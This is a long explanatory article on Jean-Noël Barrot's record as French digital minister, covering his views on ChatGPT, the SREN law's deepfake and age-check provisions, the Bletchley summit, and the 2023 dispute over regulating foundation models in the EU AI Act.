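# Jean-Noël Barrot as French digital minister, 2022–2024, and the final negotiation of the EU AI Act

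## Barrot's post and his first statements on AI, July 2022 to October 2023

Jean-Noël Barrot (born 1983) is a French economist and centrist politician who held the digital portfolio in the French government from 4 July 2022 to 11 January 2024. During those eighteen months, the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and the European Union negotiated the AI Act, its regulation on artificial intelligence. France supported the law at first, but by the end of 2023 France, Germany and Italy were resisting binding rules for the large models behind tools like ChatGPT. The three people who spoke for France on the subject were Barrot, his superior Bruno Le Maire at the economy ministry, and President Emmanuel Macron.

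Barrot was minister delegate for the digital transition and telecommunications. A minister delegate runs part of a full minister's portfolio, in this case Le Maire's, and works under that minister. Barrot succeeded Cédric O, who later criticised the AI Act from outside government. Barrot became minister delegate for European affairs in February 2024 and has been foreign minister since September 2024. Before politics he taught at MIT and at the business school HEC Paris, and according to the World AI Cannes Festival's *Jean-Noël BARROT*, his research included evaluating public support for business. This background shows in how he talked about AI, mostly in terms of investment, competition and productivity.

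AI was not one of Barrot's early priorities. *Les dossiers chauds du ministre du Numérique* (Balenieri, Dèbes and Perreau, 2022), a September interview about his agenda, listed start-up funding, possible power cuts for telecoms operators, the quality of fibre connections, new EU laws on online platforms, and small children's screen time. Barrot also complained in the interview that very large American companies had awarded themselves a de facto monopoly in cloud computing, a complaint that carried over to AI.

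### The AI Act when ChatGPT arrived

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The act sorts uses of AI into four risk categories: unacceptable, high, limited, and low or minimal (Barichella, 2023). Barrot later explained these categories to French deputies with examples. He said the law would ban AI for the mass surveillance of a population. Developers of health or transport systems, where a software failure can kill, would have to meet transparency and audit requirements before putting them on the market, while video games could use AI freely.

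In this scheme, the rules for a system depend on its intended use, but a large language model has no single use. The same model can write a poem or screen job applicants. In the 2023 debate, such models were called foundation models, meaning large AI models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. The main dispute in the negotiation became whether the law should impose duties specific to these models, even before anyone had built a product on them.

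An EU law of this kind needs the agreement of the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Each first settles its own version of the Commission's proposal. Negotiators for both then meet the Commission behind closed doors, in a trilogue, to work out a single text, which Parliament and Council must each approve. France has no separate seat in the trilogue. The country holding the Council's rotating presidency (Spain, in the second half of 2023) negotiates for all the member states, so a government that wants a different result has to win over the others in the Council.

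The Council agreed on its version of the AI Act in December 2022. Thierry Breton, then the European commissioner in charge of the file, recalled in *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that all 27 member states had agreed to the proposal with a few amendments. Over the following months, ChatGPT gained a mass audience and Parliament's committees added duties for foundation models. Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) describes these duties as perhaps the most significant departure from the Commission and Council drafts. Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (European Parliament, *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2023).

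The consultancy TNP lists several of these duties. Before release, a provider would have to register the model in an EU database, write technical documentation and usable instructions for the companies building on it, and give information on its limits and risks. It would also have to keep certain documents for ten years. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue of its early partial implementation* dated the first political negotiation to 18 July. Lawmakers hoped to finish by the end of the year, before the 2024 European elections.

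### From the parrot to the pause letter

In his best-known remark on AI, Barrot told the public radio station France Info on 20 February 2023 that ChatGPT was a fascinating tool but, in its current state, no more than "an approximate parrot" that summarised the astronomical quantities of information on the internet. Schools and universities were then arguing over essays written by chatbot, and Sciences Po in Paris had banned ChatGPT, but Barrot wanted teachers to bring it gradually into their methods. He also warned that AI acts without judgement and can lead to discrimination, manipulation and dehumanisation. The news agency EFE reported the interview.

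Two events at the end of March changed the tone of the debate. On the 29th, researchers and technology executives called for a six-month moratorium on developing more powerful AI (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Two days later, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT (Meyer, 2023, *Italy bans ChatGPT until OpenAI makes the hit A.I. respect Europe's privacy laws*).

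The following week, in an exchange that the official record dates to 5 April, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac asked Barrot whether France had a strategy for AI, in a question to the government titled *Intelligence artificielle*. Barrot spoke of early cancer detection, the need to master the technology rather than endure it, and the achievements of the national AI strategy. Saulignac then revealed that ChatGPT had written the question and pointed out that it had left out security, freedom, democracy and the threats to civilisation. He thought the proposed pause illusory and the EU too slow, and he wanted a regulatory authority set up quickly. Barrot said he had expected the follow-up and described the AI Act's division into banned, audited and permitted uses. Another Socialist, Valérie Rabault, shouted at him not to give a robot's answer to a robot's question. Her criticism was fair,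 since Barrot had not addressed the threats to civilisation.

He gave his view of the moratorium in the same period to the business newspaper La Tribune. He said that a wave of "technophilia", in which ChatGPT was going to solve all the world's problems, had been followed by a wave of technophobia, with demands for a moratorium or a ban, and that both positions were wrong. *French Digital Minister: 'ChatGPT should not be banned'*, in Techzine, also reports that he conceded that ChatGPT did not respect EU privacy law but said no when asked whether France should follow Italy. The decision belonged to the CNIL, France's independent data protection authority, rather than to him. *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies* (Blocman, 2023) notes that the CNIL opened a procedure on 13 April on five complaints about ChatGPT, one of them from a member of parliament.

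On 9 May, Barrot told the National Assembly's committee on culture and education why he thought ChatGPT should stay on the market even though it broke the law. It was his fullest explanation of that position. According to the record, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot* (2023), he saw two problems in the Italian case. The first was that OpenAI had stored its users' data improperly, which was easy to correct and which the company had partly corrected. The second was still unresolved, because generative AI needs huge samples of training data and nobody had yet shown how to reconcile that with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He thought it "senseless" to read the GDPR so strictly that it stopped AI development in Europe. He wanted technical fixes, and he also wanted the rules to evolve.

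In June, Rolland (2023) reminded Barrot in *La tech est la meilleure chance de la France de rester une grande puissance* that he had proposed revisiting parts of the GDPR in April, and that lobbies for the large platforms and the advertising industry had since called for weakening it. Barrot replied that this had never been his intention. He now asked only that Europe's data protection authorities quickly tell developers which principles to follow.

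### June 2023: "excessive"

At the May hearing, Barrot still hoped legislators would strengthen the AI Act so that people could trust the technology, and he told the deputies that the negotiations were addressing the new questions ChatGPT raised. About a month later, shortly before Parliament's vote, he told the news site Politico that Parliament's position was "excessive" and risked keeping Europe out of the history of the technology when it urgently needed to build its own generative models. AI Business's report on the interview, *France: EU AI Act is 'Excessive,' Harms Innovation*, added that he also faulted the text for leaving out intellectual property, disinformation and privacy. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since he wanted more law on what models take in and produce but less on the models themselves.

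Barrot gave his reasons on 15 June, the day after the vote, in the *Digital Sovereignty* session at VivaTech, the Paris technology fair. He said good regulation speeds up adoption, because hospitals will hesitate to buy a medical AI if nobody knows who is liable when it injures someone. The Act, he said, sets out who is responsible for what, and the Council's version did this by attaching duties to sensitive uses. He said Parliament had now put generative models under the same constraints as those critical systems, regardless of their use. He called this "going too far" and said that it would slow the development of European models in the coming months and that France would push back in the negotiation.

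Barrot was partly right, since Parliament did attach duties to models regardless of use, and a young company feels such costs more than Google does. But "the same constraints" was an overstatement, because Parliament had written a separate list for foundation models and had not moved them into the high-risk category. The duties would also have applied to American companies. Peters (2023) pointed out in *European Parliament Reaches Agreement on its Version of the Proposed EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the text covered providers of AI used in the EU wherever they were established. Barrot's own argument about liability also weakens his objection. A firm that builds a diagnostic tool on someone else's model can document and audit its product only if it knows how the model behaves and where it fails, and Parliament's list would have obliged the model's maker to provide that kind of information.

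By then Barrot had concrete examples of what he wanted to protect. On stage he praised Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher whose new Paris company, Mistral, had that week announced what Barrot called Europe's largest seed round (a first round of funding from outside investors). He also cited an American study of about 5,000 customer-service workers, in which a GPT-like assistant raised productivity by 14%, with the gains going to the least productive half. He said citizens care about that sort of change, not the details of regulation.

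### The French strategy and the generative AI committee

The strategy Barrot kept citing dates from 2018, when Macron launched it after a report by the mathematician and deputy Cédric Villani. Barrot put its budget at 1.5 billion euros. In his April answer to Saulignac, he credited it with four interdisciplinary institutes (in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and Nice), 500 additional doctoral students, 190 university chairs and twice as many graduates, and he counted 600 innovative companies in the field. The government renewed the strategy in 2021 as part of its France 2030 investment plan. On 7 June 2023, answering another deputy, Jean-François Portarrieu, in *Intelligence artificielle*, Barrot put the additional money at 1.2 billion euros, not counting anything Macron would announce for generative AI at VivaTech the following week.

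The economy ministry, not Barrot, gave another figure. In its reply to *Intelligences artificielles génératives* (Parmentier, 2023), a written question about jobs, it said that nearly 700 million euros of France 2030 was set aside for AI education and training. Both sums come from the same plan, so adding them may count some of the money twice. The ministry also pointed to BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion parameters that researchers had trained with the help of French public computing infrastructure, and admitted that staying competitive would take much more public and private investment.

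Barrot and the civil service minister, Stanislas Guerini, were to announce trials of AI inside the administration. In April, Guerini told Latombe in *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle par l'État* that the trials might cover replying to users and simplifying paperwork.

On 19 September 2023 the prime minister, Élisabeth Borne, set up a committee on generative AI to adapt the strategy and advise the government. The economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the university ENS-PSL, led the committee, which included 13 other experts. It had six months to present recommendations, and the Ministry of Culture created its own group of five experts on copyright, creative work and the reliability of information (Ministère de la Culture, 2023). Barrot left the digital portfolio before the six months were up.

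### Which risks he named, and which he left alone

Judging by how often he returned to it, Barrot worried most about dependence on foreign companies. He told Portarrieu it was out of the question for this technology to end up in the hands of "powerful private interests" on which Europe would come to depend. The worry was partly cultural. He argued at a business club on 17 April that ChatGPT reflects its designers' view of the world, and that French language and culture needed a place in such systems, according to Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023).

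Copyright came up almost as often. Barrot met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early January 2023 and told him that paying authors and journalists was a matter of justice. He said it was also efficient, because unpaid creators would stop making their work available for training. According to Barrot, Altman agreed. When a deputy brought up the parrot at the May hearing, Barrot said he had chosen the image with copyright in mind, because a parrot repeats what others have said. He admitted that he did not know who owns a work made with AI.

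Barrot treated disinformation as a major problem but proposed little to counter it. He told the committee that the AI Act would require people to label AI-generated images, but that fakes had become so easy to produce that France might also have to revise its own law. The next day he presented the bill that became the SREN law, on the regulation of online space. When a Green deputy pressed him on badly paid data workers abroad and on AI's environmental impact, he acknowledged that neither was yet fully taken into account.

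Barrot said nothing about loss of control or extinction in any of these statements, though others were raising both that spring. On 30 May researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence declaration that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported. Eight days later Portarrieu warned the Assembly of considerable risks "if we lose control" and asked about autonomous lethal weapons. Barrot replied by talking about French mathematics, the budget, and the balance between protection and innovation. At VivaTech he sat beside Olivier Sichel, deputy head of the public investor Caisse des Dépôts, who told the audience that he had signed the pause letter and liked its call for public money for AI safety research. Barrot did not respond to either point. In these months he often used the verb "maîtriser",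 to master, by which he meant France's ability to build and regulate AI rather than people's ability to keep control of a very capable system.

Two written questions about AI went unanswered while Barrot was in the post. In *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*, Ménard asked him in May 2023 how he would protect the French from badly controlled AI, citing job losses and Snapchat's chatbot. The economy ministry answered in April 2024, three months after he had left. A question from Ardouin (2023), on protecting young users from ChatGPT, lapsed in June 2024.

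## The SREN law, from the 2023 bill to its application

Barrot presented the SREN bill (*sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique*, "securing and regulating the digital space") on 10 May 2023. The launch press kit, the Ministère de l'Économie's *Sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique* (2023), set out twelve measures, none of which concerned AI. Parliament later added the deepfake offences.

Barrot argued for the bill at length on 19 September 2023, before the special committee examining it. His argument, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2023), was much the same as the one he had made for the AI Act. He said that insecurity online was weakening people's trust in digital technology just as France was investing heavily in it, so protecting people would also help the industry. He cited 18 million French victims of online crime in the previous year and two million children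 exposed to pornography every month.

He also limited the amendments he would accept from deputies to those that respected the guarantee of free expression in the 1789 Declaration of the Rights of Man and stayed within what the EU had already agreed.

The bill moved quickly at first. The Senate passed it on 5 July 2023, and the Assembly adopted its own version, the *Projet de loi visant à sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique* (2023), on 17 October. A joint committee of the two chambers did not meet until 26 March 2024, five months later (Sénat, 2024). Barrot had left the digital portfolio by then. Both chambers approved the compromise in April, and Macron promulgated the law on 21 May.

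### The deepfake offences

Article 226-8 of the French penal code already made it a crime to publish a montage of someone's words or image without their consent. But "montage" suggests an edited recording, and an AI model can produce a convincing voice or face without editing anything. The government closed this gap by adding a general deepfake offence, which was not in the bill Barrot had presented in May. It did so through an amendment during the Senate's first reading, according to the explanatory note to a later amendment in the Assemblée nationale.

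The final text, *Loi n° 2024-449 du 21 mai 2024* (Journal officiel, 2024), makes it an offence to show the public or any third party, without a person's consent, algorithm-generated visual or audio content that represents that person's image or words. The offence applies if it is not obvious that the content is AI-generated or if this is not expressly stated. The basic penalty in article 226-8 is up to a year in prison and a fine of 15,000 euros. The law raises this to two years and 45,000 euros for fakes spread online, which presumably include nearly all of them.

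Parliament made the offence wider than the government's draft. The text that the Assemblée nationale debated in October 2023 still covered only people who "publish" a fake. An amendment there proposed the phrase about showing it to the public or a third party, to cover people who reshare it too, and the final law uses that phrase. Sending a fake to one other person can now be an offence.

Barrot told the committee that the offence applied to fakes made to harm the person shown, but the final text has no such condition, so it also covers a flattering fake endorsement. He assumed that the offence did not cover obvious satire, and said nobody was going to ban the AI-era version of *Les Guignols de l'info*, a satirical puppet show. That is the sensible reading, although a literal reading of the "or" in the text could make the offence cover an obvious parody that carries no label.

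A new article, 226-8-1, makes sexual deepfakes a separate offence, even if the image is labelled as fake or is plainly fake. The penalty is up to two years in prison and 60,000 euros, or three years and 75,000 euros if the person used an online service to publish the content. This article also entered the bill during the Senate's reading. The committee report by Midy, Clapot and colleagues (2023), *Rapport fait au nom de la commission spéciale*, lists it among the articles that the deputies received from the senators. When the deputy Christophe Naegelen asked why the law should not treat all malicious fakes alike, Barrot said he wanted to keep the two offences separate because pornographic fakes were malicious by nature, while the law had to set conditions for the others.

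Both offences apply to the person who shows the fake and put no duty on the company whose model produced it. This fits Barrot's general preference for regulating uses of AI over regulating models. Two smaller AI provisions in the law require schools to teach pupils about the risks of AI-generated content and allow PEReN, a state team of data specialists that helps regulators, to collect publicly accessible data from providers of AI systems for its research.

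### Age checks on pornographic sites

French law had explicitly required pornographic sites to check users' ages since 2020, but they mostly ignored it. To get a site blocked, the authorities had to go through a judge, which was slow. The SREN law gives Arcom, France's regulator of broadcasting and online content, the power to order blocking itself.

Arcom consults the CNIL and then publishes a technical standard for the reliability and privacy of age checks. Sites have three months to comply, and must show a screen free of pornography until they have checked the visitor's age. If a site's system falls short of the standard, Arcom can give the site a month to improve it and then impose a fine of up to 150,000 euros or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

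A tougher procedure applies when minors can get into a site. Arcom sends a letter to the publisher, which has fifteen days to reply. Arcom can then publicly order it to fix the problem within another fifteen days. If the publisher does not comply, Arcom can fine it up to 250,000 euros or 4% of turnover, and can tell internet providers to block the site within 48 hours and search engines to stop listing it. A block can last up to two years. The publisher has five days to challenge it in an administrative court, which must rule within a month.

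The law has these two procedures because of an objection Barrot could not answer in September. The deputy Laurent Esquenet-Goxes feared that a site could meet Arcom's standard, still let children in, and claim to have done its duty. Barrot said he would welcome a text that covered both the means and the result, but that nobody had found one the justice ministry thought solid enough. The Sénat's *Tableau comparatif*, which sets the two chambers' versions side by side, shows that the senators had tied the penalties to the technical standard and that the Assembly, a few weeks later, added a separate penalty for letting minors in. The final law keeps both penalties.

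Privacy was the harder dispute. Sophia Chikirou, of the left-wing party La France insoumise, said that age checks had failed in Britain and Australia and that they violated a right to anonymity. The day before, Barrot had invited the Australian online safety commissioner to his office to ask about this. He considered both failures political. He said that the Australian government had refused to fund a trial because of public worries about privacy, and that Boris Johnson had stopped the British one with elections approaching.

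Barrot's answer was "double anonymity", in which a third party confirms that a visitor is an adult without telling the site who the visitor is or learning which site asked. This answers the worry about a register of who watches what, provided the two companies do not share data. It does nothing about virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user appear to be in another country, a problem that Chikirou's colleague Andy Kerbrat raised. Barrot replied that a third of the Australian children aged 10 to 13 who had seen pornography had come across it by accident, and that even an imperfect check would protect children like them. He admitted that the French trials of double anonymity were not yet running at full speed.

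Chikirou also accused him of bypassing the courts. Barrot said that the Constitutional Council allowed an independent authority to take such decisions when the illegality was manifest, and that Arcom would only be checking whether a technical system worked. This description of Arcom's role fits the first procedure better than the second, in which Arcom has to establish that a site is breaking criminal law.

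### Scam sites and banned accounts

Under the scam filter, which Macron had promised, an authorised official must first find that a site is manifestly designed for certain kinds of fraud, such as imitating a bank's website to collect card details. If the publisher has supplied contact details, the authority then gives it five days to respond. At the same time, the authority tells browser makers to show visitors a warning for seven days. If the publisher cannot be reached or has no good answer, the authority can order internet providers to block the site for up to three months, and can later extend the block. An independent person appointed by the CNIL checks the decisions and can overrule them.

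Idir Boumertit, also of La France insoumise, said that no democratic country had dared to let an administrative authority block sites in this way. Barrot cited Belgium, Britain and Spain as counterexamples and pointed to the short list of offences. Philippe Ballard of the far-right Rassemblement national complained, by contrast, that an appeal suspends the block and leaves people exposed in the meantime. Barrot said that the CNIL had asked for this rule and that a real scammer was unlikely to come forward to appeal.

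Criminal courts impose the bans from social networks. A judge who convicts someone of harassment, or of one of many other listed offences, can also order the accounts used to commit it suspended for up to six months, or a year for a repeat offender. The list includes the new deepfake offences. The person may not open new accounts on the same services during the suspension, and a platform that fails to block a suspended account risks a fine of 75,000 euros.

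Chikirou thought enforcing the ban would require platforms to check everyone's identity. The bill originally obliged them to act against a banned person's other accounts, according to the Sénat's summary, *Sécuriser et réguler l'espace numérique* (2023). The final law only allows them to do so, within the limits of data protection law. This change largely answers her objection, but it also makes the ban easier to evade.

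Some on Barrot's own side wanted to go further. Paul Midy, the bill's lead rapporteur in the Assembly, had opened a debate on online anonymity with a proposal that Latombe called the "number plate" amendment. Barrot preferred a voluntary scheme, in which users could have a third party certify their identity and choose to interact only with other certified users. He would not support writing even this scheme into French law, because he thought it would conflict with EU law.

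The senators also added an offence of "online insult", punishable by a fixed fine, for content that offends someone's dignity or creates an intimidating, hostile or offensive situation. Barrot had warned in September that the idea was full of pitfalls and that judges should interpret anything that was not obvious. After the final vote, La France insoumise's deputies referred the law to the Constitutional Council, in Panot (2024), *Recours au Conseil constitutionnel*. On 17 May 2024 the Council struck down the offence as an unnecessary and disproportionate restriction on free expression, according to a later parliamentary question on online abuse. It also struck down three other articles.

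### Cloud providers and the dispute over EU law

Barrot had complained about American dominance of cloud computing since his first months in office. According to the Senate's summary, Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about 70% of the French market, and the fees for moving data out could reach 80 times the real cost. Providers also gave start-ups free credits, which drew them in before they faced the cost of leaving. The law limits credits to one year and forbids providers from making them conditional on exclusivity. The government had promised in its press kit that customers would pay no transfer fees when they changed provider, but the final law still lets providers charge what the transfer costs them.

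These rules anticipated the Data Act, an EU law still under negotiation when Barrot presented the bill. Marietta Karamanli, a Socialist who reported on the bill for the Assembly's European affairs committee, thought this was a mistake. She pointed out that the limits on credits were in the French bill in May, but EU negotiators left them out of their compromise in June. Barrot conceded that legislating ahead of the EU was perhaps not the most elegant method, but defended it as safer than adding national rules on top of EU ones.

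Much of the remaining text applies two EU laws from 2022. The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes online platforms act on illegal content that users report, and makes the largest ones assess and reduce the risks they create. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) stops dominant technology companies from favouring their own products. Both apply directly in every member state, and at least three of the twelve measures in the press kit, including the ban on advertising targeted at minors, were EU rules already in force. France still had to choose its enforcers. Arcom coordinates enforcement of the DSA, and the consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, supervises online marketplaces. The competition authority and the economy ministry help the European Commission investigate under the DMA. Karamanli questioned whether the DGCCRF, which answers to a minister, was independent enough. Barrot said there were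 safeguards and that the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser and highest administrative court, had approved the arrangement.

The Commission's main concern was that France might regulate platforms that EU law already covered. Karamanli mentioned the Commission's informal warnings, and Barrot told Latombe that it wrote to France regularly and would object within weeks if the deputies went too far. Companies could then use its objections against France in the European courts. The age checks were especially open to challenge because, under the EU's e-commerce directive, an online service is regulated mainly by the country where it is established. The final law therefore applies the age checks automatically only to sites established in France or outside the EU. For a site in another member state, France must first follow the directive's procedure for exceptions, and two ministers must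 then name the site in an order, which takes effect three months later.

### What has taken effect

The deepfake offences and the account bans needed no further decree, but most of the other measures did. The Assembly's online table of implementing decrees, whose latest entries date from 28 April 2025, lists the decree on Arcom's blocking powers as issued in December 2024. It shows no decree yet issued for the limits on cloud credits, PEReN's new power to collect data from AI providers, or the scam filter, whose decree the government had planned for November 2024.

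The age-check duty was the first part of the law to reach the courts. In February 2025 the government used the special procedure to issue a ministerial order applying the duty to 17 pornographic sites established elsewhere in the EU. Aylo, the owner of Pornhub, blocked French visitors from its sites in June in protest. The Paris administrative court suspended the order on 16 June, but the Conseil d'État overturned the suspension on 15 July, restoring the duty for those sites.

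## November 2023: the Bletchley Park summit and the joint paper on foundation models

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Le Maire and Barrot represented France, according to *L'harmonisation des règles concernant l'intelligence artificielle*, a report by the deputy Constance Le Grip (2023) to the National Assembly's European affairs committee. The summit dealt with "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, and the extreme risks they might pose. In October, Le Monde (2023) reported that Barrot was among those who saw the British focus on these risks as complementary to the AI Act.

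### What France endorsed at Bletchley

France joined 27 other countries and the EU in endorsing the Bletchley Declaration. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the signatories agreed that frontier AI could pose substantial risks through deliberate misuse or unintended problems of control, and worried most about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They accepted that the models' most significant capabilities could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that developers had a particular responsibility to test for it. France thus endorsed the warning about control that Barrot had left unanswered when Portarrieu raised it in June, but it committed itself to little more than supporting a research network and continuing the talks.

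The second day's statement on testing was more specific. It covered a smaller group of ten countries (including France but not China), the EU and ten companies, including Mistral. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants acknowledged that new frontier models needed rigorous assessment before and after release. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries. In France, this could apply to Mistral's models if they ever became powerful enough. Governments also planned to invest in public testing capacity and to share results where they safely could. The statement set no deadlines, and any evaluations would follow each country's own laws.

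Le Maire did most of the talking for France. He told reporters that nobody really knew what the long-term risks might be, so states and companies should together put in place "the first pillars" of regulation. But he said innovation had to come before regulation, and he wanted rules under which a "European OpenAI" could emerge. Computer Weekly's *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister* took its title from his reply to a question about the human rights records of some signatories. He defended the invitation to China, saying it would be a mistake to leave it out.

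In a press release quoted by Fox News, Barrot explained why France had offered to host the next in-person summit. He called security "a crucial issue for the years to come" and said it was therefore natural for France to hold the second edition. He also described the country as a European leader in AI, which, unlike the importance of security, was a reason to choose France in particular. In the same release, Le Maire said that "certain developments and uses of AI" posed security risks. Macron's office, in a separate statement, welcomed joint work on the risks that certain frontier models could cause.

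France held the summit in Paris from 6 to 11 February 2025 as the AI Action Summit, and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, presented its work there in a strand on trustworthy AI, according to its *Sommet pour l’action sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025). A speech at the summit, reproduced by Vie publique, emphasized faith in progress and pride in 109 billion euros of investment.

### From apparent consensus to collapse

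Barrot had said in June that France would push back against Parliament's rules for foundation models. After the trilogue of 24 October, however, Parliament and the Council appeared to agree on a compromise, a two-tier approach with basic duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that for the upper tier the negotiators were considering regular vetting by outsiders, checks by independent auditors and a strategy for reducing risks.

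The Spanish presidency followed with a draft on 5 November. On 9 November France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, and the next day Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, ending it. On 18 November the three governments circulated their alternative in a non-paper, an informal position document.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* called this a U-turn. The word fits Germany and Italy better than France, whose digital minister had been making the same objection since the summer. A source close to the negotiations told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany had moved increasingly toward the French position.

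The dispute seems to have caught some of Macron's deputies unprepared. Le Grip presented her report on 15 November, five days after the walkout, and said there was very broad agreement on the law's main principles. She listed governance and police use as the open questions, but not foundation models, although she had argued for light rules on them a few minutes earlier.

The member states were due to discuss the non-paper on 21 November, and technical talks with Parliament were due on the 24th. By the 27th the Commission had drafted a compromise that dropped the term "foundation models" but still required the makers of particularly powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring (Meyer, 2023, *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*). The last scheduled trilogue was on 6 December, and the European elections the following June left little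 time after that.

### What the three governments proposed

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* is short and in places clumsily written. The governments acknowledged the need for comprehensive regulation of AI systems, then said that the AI Act governs uses of AI, "not the technology as such", because the risks lie in the uses. They therefore wanted the law to cover general-purpose systems that people can put to specific uses, and to treat the underlying models separately. Under this division, as Meyer explained, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model that powered it.

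The governments rejected both "un-tested norms" and the two-tier approach for foundation models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct, which could draw on principles the G7 had agreed in its Hiroshima process.

The mandatory part was the model card, which every developer of a foundation model would have to write and make available. It would explain how the model worked, its capabilities and its limits. The governments gave examples taken from industry practice: the number of parameters (the internal values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. They did not mention the training data or copyright.

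A governance body "could" help write guidelines and check that developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would publish any suspected breach. There would be no sanctions at first. The governments would consider them only after a fixed observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency requirements and failed to correct reported breaches. Any system of sanctions would first require an analysis and an impact assessment.

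If a developer left the bias results out of its model card, a company building on the model could complain, and the authority could then publish the suspected breach. A developer that still did nothing would lose some reputation and perhaps some customers, but it would not be fined. The next developer to do the same would not be fined either, until officials had finished their study and, presumably, legislators had written new penalties.

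Publication could still hurt a company, particularly a young one that depends on a few large clients, and the governments wanted to allow it on suspicion alone. It would matter much less to a company the size of Google.

A bigger weakness was that the sanctions clause covered only breaches of transparency. A developer could honestly report that its model had failed a security test, release it anyway, and avoid any future penalty. The standard for the cards was also to come from developers' own best practices, which were poor. A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that model providers rarely disclosed adequate information about their data, computing power and deployment.

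### The case for leaving models out of the law

Supporters of the paper mostly wanted to protect European competitors. Barrot had told Politico in June, in remarks relayed by AI Business, that the aim was to see European dialogue systems develop, rather than have non-European ones set up in Europe. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said after a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry in October that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI in Europe. About 150 European companies had warned in an open letter that Parliament's rules would bring disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks.

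Le Grip also thought that rules for large models should rest on proven risks, and that heavy constraints so early in the chain of production could stop an industry from forming. She feared that a law on such a fast-moving technology would soon be obsolete, and asked for an early revision date. The risk of obsolescence was the best argument for codes of conduct, since governments can change a code faster than an EU regulation. But it works better against detailed technical rules than against a general duty to test a model and document the results. Three days before her own government asked for self-regulation of models, Le Grip told the committee that the Commission had proposed a regulation because self-regulation could not have given companies a single, secure legal framework across the EU.

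Cédric O, Barrot's predecessor and by then a co-founder of Mistral, gave the most vivid version of the argument about use in May 2026. He told a French parliamentary inquiry that the law does not regulate hammers but does forbid hitting people with them (National Assembly, *Compte rendu n° 45*, 2026). He saw no sense in placing duties on a model because of the computing power used to train it, when someone might use it to study clouds or recommend cat videos. The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where to strike. A simpler objection is that a hammer's maker is still responsible if the head flies off.

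The argument about competitors is especially hard to make against the two-tier approach. The Future Society, a think tank, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the strictest category, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. Mistral then had about twenty employees. The upper tier would therefore have burdened mainly the American companies that France wanted Mistral to catch up with. Google wanted negotiators to reject that tier, while Microsoft wanted duties for the most capable models only. France may have been planning for Mistral to reach the upper tier eventually, but until then its position helped Google more than it helped Mistral.

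### The case against

Fourteen AI specialists set out the main objection in Le Monde on 27 November. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l’intelligence artificielle* (Bengio, Chatila and Miailhe, 2023) distinguished training a foundation model from a second stage, in which other companies build products on it. The specialists argued that the models are unreliable and that even their designers do not fully understand them. If the law regulated only the second stage, they warned, European manufacturers and small firms would carry the legal responsibility for faults in models they did not make, while the suppliers would escape it.

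This objection implies that the French position would hurt European competitiveness. Far more European companies were likely to use foundation models than to train them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected to see mostly European applications built on American models. If he was right, the three governments were proposing to regulate European application builders while letting American model makers write their own model cards. Bengio and colleagues also thought that compliance would give European model makers a label of trust they could use as a selling point.

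The second objection concerns testing. A company that builds on someone else's model usually has no access to the training data and cannot repair the model's faults. It can also do little about a model that helps strangers commit fraud or cyberattacks through other products. Parliament's text would have required independent experts to test models before release and regularly afterwards. Bengio and colleagues wrote that replacing such duties with a voluntary code would make their application very uncertain. The word "voluntary" was not quite fair, because the proposal made a model card compulsory, but it did leave the testing itself to the developer.

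Parliament's negotiators insisted on binding duties, though they had looked for a way around the deadlock. On 15 November Brando Benifei, one of the two lead negotiators, suggested leaving the rules for models to a future AI body and to implementing acts, though he said this was not the outcome he wanted. After the non-paper, the German conservative Axel Voss, who had earlier resisted classing tools like ChatGPT as high-risk, wrote that Parliament could not accept it. He pointed out that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and duties to provide information, which was what Parliament was asking for.

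### Mistral, Cédric O and Aleph Alpha

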